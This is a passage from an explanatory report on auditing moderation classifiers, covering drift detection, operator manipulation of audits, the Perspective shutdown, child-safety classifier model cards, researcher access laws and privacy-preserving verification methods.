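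If a service always gives the same text the same score, any difference means something has changed, and step 4 needs no statistics. Otherwise the auditor needs a two-sample test, which estimates how likely a difference is to arise by chance. Suppose one text scores 0.61, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.63 in January, and 0.64, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.66 in June. The averages differ by 0.03. A permutation test compares this difference with the differences from all 70 ways to divide the eight scores into two groups of four. Only two of them produce a difference that large, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

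The auditor should compare each text's score with its own earlier scores. If an update raised the score of a sentence about Muslims from 0.12 to 0.36 and lowered the score of the same sentence about Christians from 0.36 to 0.12, the panel's overall distribution of scores would not change. Weekly testing at a 5% significance level will produce two or three false alarms a year even if the classifier never changes, so the auditor should use a stricter level or rescore the panel before announcing a change.

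Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind for chatbots, whose outputs are texts and not scores. They collect answers to the same prompts from two sources and measure how similar the answers are, by counting the positions at which both have the same token. They then calculate

distance = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

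If answers match at 30% of positions both within each sample and between the samples, the distance is zero. If the match rate between the samples is only 22%, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.16. A permutation test can then show whether a distance this large is likely to be chance. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as compressing a model to save money. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave measurably different answers from the models Meta had released. To monitor a single service over time, an auditor would use an earlier sample from that service as the reference.

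Later research suggests that unannounced changes are common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 189 language model services checked hourly for more than four months. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights. So an auditor who tests Llama Guard through a hosting company, rather than on their own computer, should monitor it for changes too.

Monitoring can be cheap. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer in two ways, since a tiny change in the model can then alter which answer it gives. This cost a thirtieth as much as the next best black-box method. For a classifier that returns only verdicts, the equivalent would be texts right at the boundary between flagged and allowed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses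 a fixed set of ordinary prompts instead, noting that borderline prompts may stop working after a change moves the boundary. A panel can include both kinds.

All these methods were designed for models that write text, and a classifier's single score contains much less information than a paragraph. A panel also can't show what the operator changed or whether the classifier got better. A panel with no Hindi may miss an update aimed only at Hindi, although retraining often has side effects elsewhere. For example, Gao and colleagues could detect that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code from how it continued Wikipedia articles.

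### What will remain of Perspective

Auditors will soon be unable to monitor Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will run until 31 December 2026 and that the company won't directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher limits after February. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

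Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers. Researchers tested Perspective as a detector of toxic language or hate speech in 83 of them, and used its scores to evaluate language models in 61, to study online discussion in 50 and to filter training data in 29. The other 18 were critiques of the tool. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat the scoring in any of these papers.

To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and released the scores for 5.9 million texts. Each record contains six scores, the time of the query and an identifier that links it to the original dataset. The archive leaves out the texts, so researchers have to find them in the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available. The archive also lacks version numbers because Perspective doesn't report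 them.

The archive includes HateCheck, so researchers can still use these scores to recalculate Perspective's error rates on it at a cut-off of 0.7 instead of 0.5. It also includes Jigsaw's template sentences, so they can compare the scores for different identity terms. They could also have new annotators relabel the news-site comments in Civil Comments and measure how well the old scores match the new labels. Two of the German-language datasets appear twice, as an original and a mirror copy. If the two copies went through Perspective on different days, a mismatch between their scores could reveal an update during the summer.

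The archive can't be used for questions that need a new query. Nobody will be able to find out how Perspective would have scored a slur coined in 2027 or a new counterfactual version of an archived comment, or to calculate new Shapley values. A researcher could train a surrogate on the 5.9 million scores and query that instead, but could no longer check its scores for new texts against Perspective's.

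### Special answers for auditors

An operator that can recognise an auditor can pass the audit without fixing the classifier. An account registered to a university, thousands of nearly identical sentences or a well-known test suite could reveal the auditor. The operator could then send those requests to a different model or change some of the answers.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case that Reuters reported in 2025. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public Ad Library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. The regulators' searches would therefore have made scam advertisements look rarer than they were.

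A few changed answers can be enough. Suppose an auditor sends 200 texts about each of two religions, and the classifier flags 30 about the first and 20 about the second. The gap is five percentage points, and the auditor's limit is four. If the operator changes two of the 30 flags to "allowed", the classifier passes. In general, with a group size equal to that of the smaller group,

answers to change = (true gap − permitted gap) × group size = (0.05 − 0.04) × 200 = 2

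To catch this, the auditor can include check texts for which they already know the classifier's real answers, perhaps because they sent the same texts earlier from an ordinary account. If 50 of the 400 texts are check texts and the operator can't tell which, the chance that it changes the answer to at least one of them is about 1 − (1 − 2/400)⁵⁰, or 22%. With five check texts, the chance is 2.5%.

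*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that once an operator manipulates more than a certain share of its answers, an auditor with no other source of information can't distinguish them from a fair classifier's, however many queries they send. A second source could be the service's public website. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) similarly requires the auditor to have some idea in advance of which answers are likely. Labels from human annotators could provide this, but a classifier may disagree with the annotators because of ordinary errors rather than manipulation.

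Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the test as well. The operator labels a much larger set of texts and commits to those answers, so that it can't alter them later. The auditor then retrieves a random sample using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that prevents the operator from seeing which answers the auditor has read. To be confident of passing, the operator has to change answers throughout the larger set, which makes it more likely to change its answer to a check text.

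The calculations assumed that the operator wanted to hide half of its gap and that the auditor had 50 check texts. For a classifier trained on records of criminal defendants, hiding the sample raised the chance of detecting a manipulated racial gap from 68% to 90%. For one trained on the tweets in HateDay, the chance of detecting a manipulated gap between language groups rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. That gap was 0.8 percentage points, and the smaller group made up 8% of the texts, so the operator needed to change only 26 of 36,450 answers. The method did worst on the data closest to content moderation, though many auditors wouldn't worry much about such a small gap. It also requires either a cooperative operator or a regulator with the power to compel cooperation.

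### After the audit

An operator could also answer honestly during the audit and switch models afterwards. Godinot and colleagues address this threat in a 2024 theorem. The new model has to give the same answers to the audited texts, since the auditor could send them again. They also tested how much the operator could still change the gap between groups, using tables of personal data and audits that covered 10% of the records. On the two larger datasets, simple models such as linear classifiers could change the gap only slightly. The most flexible models could still move it across almost its whole range on two of the three datasets.

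Large language models are very flexible, so an operator that knew which texts were in an auditor's panel could keep the scores on those texts constant while changing how the classifier treats everything else. A fixed panel works well for detecting ordinary updates but is weak against this kind of deception. An auditor who suspects it should add new, unpublished texts to each round and compare their results with those of earlier random samples.

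### False reasons

Operators can also misrepresent why the classifier made a decision. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. Someone who is turned away can't prove the reason is false from their own refusal alone, but they can if they see another person admitted in the same shoes.

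Le Merrer and Trédan prove that an auditor can't detect a false explanation from that explanation alone, because the operator can always invent a harmless rule that fits one decision. An auditor can prove the lie by finding two cases that are identical in every respect the operator is permitted to consider but receive different decisions. For instance, if a platform says it removed a comment for violent language, an auditor could post the same comment about another group. If that version stays up, and the swap hasn't otherwise changed the meaning, violent language can't be the whole reason.

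Such pairs can be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained neural networks on records of German bank customers to predict who was a credit risk. Changing a customer's employment, sex and marital status, age and status as a foreigner all at once altered 4.25% of the decisions. Changing only sex and marital status altered 0.27%. They estimate that a user would need to test 160 pairs of the first kind or 2,555 of the second to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction. The average rates imply about 110 and 1,700, but a service that limits requests could still easily stop one person from testing enough pairs.

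### Differences without deception

An auditor and an ordinary user can get different results even from an honest company. For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT in October 2025, through both the public websites and the developer interfaces (APIs). They conclude that the websites consistently moderate more than the APIs.

The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Two of the researchers judged Gemini's website more restrictive on six statements and its API more restrictive on four. For ChatGPT, the figures were three and one. Differences this small could easily be chance, especially as the study compared only one answer per statement from each interface. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as an automated judge, produced much larger differences (42 to 6 for Gemini and 78 to 5 for ChatGPT), but it agreed with the human judges on only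 14% of the ChatGPT cases. A separate classifier detected moderation in 89% of Gemini's API answers and 78% of its website answers, the reverse of the general claim.

The answers did differ clearly in length. ChatGPT's averaged 2,752 characters on the website and 1,389 through the API, while Gemini's were about a quarter shorter on the website than through the API. Lipphardt and colleagues say they can't tell whether policy, technical constraints or something else caused the differences. Their set-up may have contributed, because they gave the API an instruction as a separate system prompt but typed it into the message on the websites.

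The study tested chatbots, but classifiers can produce similar mismatches. A forum might check comments against its own list of banned words or shorten long ones before sending them to OpenAI's endpoint. On Twitch, some test messages seem to have disappeared before reaching AutoMod. The current version of *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* also cites significant discrepancies that researchers found between TikTok's official API and its public interface around the 2024 European Parliament elections.

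An auditor can measure such a mismatch by sending a random sample of texts through both interfaces on the same day, repeating each text several times. If the two interfaces give different verdicts on 8% of the texts, but repeated tests on the same interface give different verdicts on only 1%, the API results don't fully describe what users experience. The auditor should publish both figures and ask the operator to explain the difference before accusing it of cheating.

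## What can be checked when testing itself is restricted?

Most countries forbid possession of child sexual abuse images, so developers can't share the training data of a classifier that detects them, and outside researchers can't assemble a test set. An auditor can legally write a threat, store it and send it to a classifier, but doing the same with these images would be a crime.

Auditors can't avoid this restriction by using OpenAI's moderation endpoint. OpenAI tells developers not to send it even suspected abuse images, and the endpoint's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. An image sent without text always scores 0 in that category, which an auditor could mistake for a clean result.

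### OpenAI's abuse-image classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a separate classifier for these images, built with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives reports of such material. Approved organisations can use it for free, but according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), they must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Few university researchers who only want to measure error rates would have either.

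OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document describing how a model was built, what it is for and how well it works. ROOST, a nonprofit whose free moderation software supports the new classifier, calls this the first model card for a classifier of this kind. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, highlight its results by estimated age, race and sex. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for images tagged as showing Black children was therefore about two and a half to four times as high as for the other groups.

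Chance alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large. A rate of 61.3% requires at least 31 images, of which the classifier would have caught 19. Even with only 31 images, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way, so the top of the range would be about 78%, still below 84.5%. This assumes the images are independent, but many could come from the same few cases.

The cause of the racial gap is much harder to establish. ROOST reports that the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children. If a larger share of the images tagged as Black showed very young children, age could account for part of the gap. Testing this would require comparing children of the same age across racial groups, using images that only a few organisations are allowed to hold. The tags are also estimates, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure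 physical appearance.

They argue that the card still lets organisations choose better thresholds and decide when a person should review an image. They say it also shows developers and funders what to improve, and could lead to standard measures for comparing classifiers over time. One of the article's five authors, Camille François, is ROOST's founding president, so the praise is not entirely disinterested.

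Other figures come from OpenAI and its early customers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) relays four of them.

| Source of the figure | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48% fewer flags than its older tool, with about the same number of abusive images found | How many abusive images both tools missed |
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse images | How many abusive images scored lower |
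| invideo AI | One flagged case in four led to a ban | Whether the other cases were errors or didn't meet the company's standard for a ban |
| SafetyKit | The classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | How many innocent drawings it flagged |

OpenAI adds that an image flagged by the new tool is about twice as likely to be abusive. This follows from the first row, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes precision 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times as high. But precision could have risen from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 77%, and reviewers' workloads would be very different in the two cases.

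Outsiders can check whether the published figures are consistent with each other, but not whether the labels were right, whether the test images resemble those on a particular website, or whether a competitor's classifier would do better. No other developer has published a comparable card. Claudia Peersman of the University of Bristol has studied such tools, and Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* reports that they often do worse for victims from underrepresented backgrounds. OpenAI's classifier may therefore be typical rather than unusually biased.

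### Sending the classifier to the images

*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test these classifiers without sharing illegal images. A trusted body such as NCMEC would keep a set of verified images on a closed server. Developers would submit their models to the server, which would run the same test on each one and return error rates by type of content, demographic group and source of the image.

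According to ROOST, OpenAI's card also calls for shared, independent benchmarking. ROOST has begun its own research on the accuracy of these tools. The UK government set a partial precedent when it funded five prototype tools for protecting children in encrypted messaging and asked REPHRAIN, a national research centre, to evaluate them. *Towards a framework for evaluating CSAM prevention and detection* describes this as the first independent public evaluation of automated industry tools for online child protection. But commercial suppliers may be less willing to take part than the developers of these government-funded prototypes.

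As with private test cases for text, the server's operator would have to keep the images secret from developers and add new material regularly. ROOST notes that OpenAI has not yet tested its classifier on video, so a server containing only photographs would still leave video untested.

### Limits on ordinary testing

Testing a text classifier is usually legal, but operators can still make it difficult. Computing exact Shapley values for a 20-word sentence requires testing about a million versions of it, which would take 12 days if an operator allows only one request per second. Spreading the work over several accounts is faster but may break the terms of service.

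Terms of service often forbid fake accounts, automated requests and training a model on a service's outputs. Some classifiers, such as Twitch's AutoMod, have no public interface, so an auditor can reach them only by posting to the product, which may require fake accounts and automated requests. BAFA requires training surrogate models on the service's outputs.

### A right of access in Europe

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets "vetted" researchers request private data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include discrimination and threats to free expression. A study of wrongful removals of Arabic posts would fit.

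Researchers apply to a national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. If the regulator approves, it makes a formal request to the platform. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must propose an alternative.

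Access under the Act could give auditors much of what queries can't, such as internal test results or records of overturned decisions. The Act's preamble includes training data for moderation systems in what regulators themselves may demand. A vetted researcher still has to justify each request, and would probably have to analyse sensitive data in a secure environment.

The delegated act, which sets the detailed rules for vetted access, took effect on 29 October 2025. The best-known early enforcement concerned a simpler part of Article 40, which covers data already visible to the public. That month, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to this data too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission has shown that it will enforce Article 40, but public posts reveal little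 about a classifier, and these cases don't establish how well vetted access works for moderation records or training data.

A supplier such as Jigsaw seems to fall outside Article 40, because the duty applies to designated platforms and search engines, and Perspective scored texts for other companies' websites. A researcher could ask a designated platform how it used Perspective, but the platform could truthfully answer that it didn't have Jigsaw's training data. Not having the data is one of the two grounds for changing a request. Jigsaw might still be covered because it belongs to Google, whose YouTube and Search are both designated services. Article 40 would be even harder to apply to an independent supplier.

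### Protection in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that protects good-faith researchers who break a website's terms to test it, but court decisions have reduced the risk of prosecution. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to create fictitious job seekers to test employment websites for discrimination. A federal court held that merely breaking the websites' terms would not violate the main anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed authorised access under the Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain.

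Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy defines that research as testing for security flaws, so a study of whether a classifier treats Muslims and Christians differently may not qualify. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing for breach of contract or closing a researcher's account. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the platform.

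In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered an exemption that would let researchers bypass digital locks to study bias and other harms in generative AI. It declined to recommend one, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control over their services rather than from the legal ban on bypassing locks. An operator could address that problem more directly by promising not to sue or suspend good-faith researchers, but it could choose whom the promise covered.

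### Questions that return only totals

If a platform can't show researchers its users' posts, it can run a researcher's program on the posts and return only the totals. For example, the program could count how many removals the platform reversed on appeal in each language. This would give researchers useful information without anyone outside the company reading a post.

Totals can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose a researcher asks how many of the 41 members of a support group had a message flagged for self-harm, then asks the same about 40 of them. The difference between the two answers reveals whether the remaining member had a flagged message.

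Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. If one person can change a count by at most 1, a common method adds noise with

standard deviation = √2 / ε

where a smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. With ε at 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14. This makes almost no difference to a count of 5,000 reversals in English, but a count of 20 in Kiswahili could easily come back as 6 or 34. The privacy cost of several questions about the same people adds up, so ten questions at this setting use a total ε of 1, and the operator eventually has to stop answering. The languages with the fewest records, where auditors often suspect the worst errors, will therefore have the least precise results.

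The method also assumes that the platform's records are complete and genuine. Data on appeal reversals exclude users who didn't appeal, and if a program returns only totals, the researcher won't see an unusual group of posts that would have led to a better question.

### Proof that a stated model gave the answer

A closed evaluation server has a similar weakness, since a developer could submit one model and sell another. Cryptographic proofs can address this without revealing the model's weights:

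1. The operator publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the weights. In practice, the operator can't find different weights that match the same code.
2. The operator answers a request and gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed weights produced the answer but reveals nothing else about them.
3. The auditor checks the proof against the published code.

Generating such proofs takes far more computation than running the model, so an operator would probably prove only a sample of its answers. To stop the operator from using the committed model only when it expects a check, the auditor can require signed records of all the answers before choosing the sample. If the operator used a different model for 1% of the answers, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one for which the operator couldn't produce a valid proof.

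An operator could also commit to a private test set and prove the model's error rate on it. The proof wouldn't establish that the labels are correct or that the test set resembles real traffic, so a valid proof of a 1% miss rate on very easy images would be nearly useless. The proof also wouldn't cover a word list or a human review stage outside the model unless the operator included it in the records.

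### Estimating errors without reading the messages

Some AI companies promise business customers that they won't keep their data or let employees see it, so even the operator's staff aren't allowed to read users' messages. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tried to estimate under these conditions how often a guard model is wrong.

Their method trains a second model, the correctness model, on labelled public texts to recognize when the guard tends to be right or wrong. The correctness model is then given each private message with the guard's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is correct. The researchers, all at Microsoft, tested the method on 13 public datasets. To imitate unfamiliar private traffic, they held out one dataset at a time and developed the correctness model on the other 12. The three guards were open models standing in for closed commercial ones.

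The most successful versions gave GPT-5.4 instructions and ten labelled examples. In a stricter setting, where not even a model may read the messages, a small network instead received a "fingerprint" of each message, a string of 3,072 ones and zeros with added noise. The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether the guard was right. The first column is also the score a method would get by assuming the guard is always right.

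| Guard | Guard's own accuracy | Best GPT-5.4 version | Fingerprints only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% | 72% |

GPT-5.4 clearly helped, but the fingerprints had removed most of the useful information. The GPT-5.4 version also essentially checks one model's judgments against another's, so it will miss errors that both models make, such as mistaking a reclaimed slur for an attack.

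Faulkner and colleagues also used smaller correctness models, which return a probability, to rank the guards' verdicts by apparent reliability. The guards were wrong on 33% to 44% of the texts overall. With the best correctness model for each guard, the top-ranked 24% to 36% of verdicts had an error rate of at most 10%. An operator could accept those verdicts and send the remaining texts to a stronger system.

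The probabilities were much less accurate as estimates. Even for the best model, confidence and actual accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points on average. A model can still rank verdicts well. Suppose it gives 100 verdicts a 90% chance of being right and another 100 a 70% chance, but the true figures are 70% and 40%. The model ranks the two groups correctly, but its probabilities average 80% when the overall accuracy is 55%. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for ranking doubtful decisions, not for measuring a guard's overall accuracy.

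The datasets limit the result too. Most of them cover attempts to trick an AI system, such as instructions hidden in a document, and only two consist mainly of plain harmful requests. The study provides little evidence about hate speech or harassment. An outside auditor would also need the operator's cooperation, because someone has to run the correctness model on the private messages.

### How much should operators publish?

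Operators have two main objections to publishing more about child safety classifiers, and François and colleagues accept both as legitimate. Publishing a classifier's weaknesses could help abusers evade it. And because no standard test exists, the first company to publish imperfect results has nothing to compare them with, and may face criticism or lawsuits that competitors avoid by publishing nothing.

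François and colleagues answer the first objection by saying that abusers find weaknesses anyway, and that a safe system should have several layers of protection so that no single failure defeats it. Error rates would be of little help to an abuser, but an auditor who finds an edit that reliably gets an abuse image past the classifier should report it only to the operator. Secrecy also hinders child safety work. François and colleagues say that companies routinely give up on child safety tools because they can't evaluate them, and that the lack of technical transparency has halted some child safety programmes in the EU.

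They answer the second objection by asking companies to publish the imperfect tests they already have, along with the tests' known limitations. OpenAI's card is a useful test case because it made the racial gap public, and Rodriguez and colleagues responded mostly with praise, though they expect OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement.

OpenAI also discloses in *Omni moderation information for developers* that it added 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier moderation model to reduce bias. It made them by filling templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group or an object such as "black blanket". On hateful content, the model's area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.417 to 0.551. As with ShieldGemma's altered copies, good results on similar templates may not extend to other text.

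The Oversight Board has called for independent oversight of Meta's move to language models, and for enough data to assess how well they perform. In an October 2026 document, the Board also promises guidance for all companies that use such models. The document contains no findings yet, and because the Board's access to Meta's system is confidential, other researchers may be able to read its conclusions but not check them. The document includes six questions for the public, but none is directly about whether outside researchers should get similar access.
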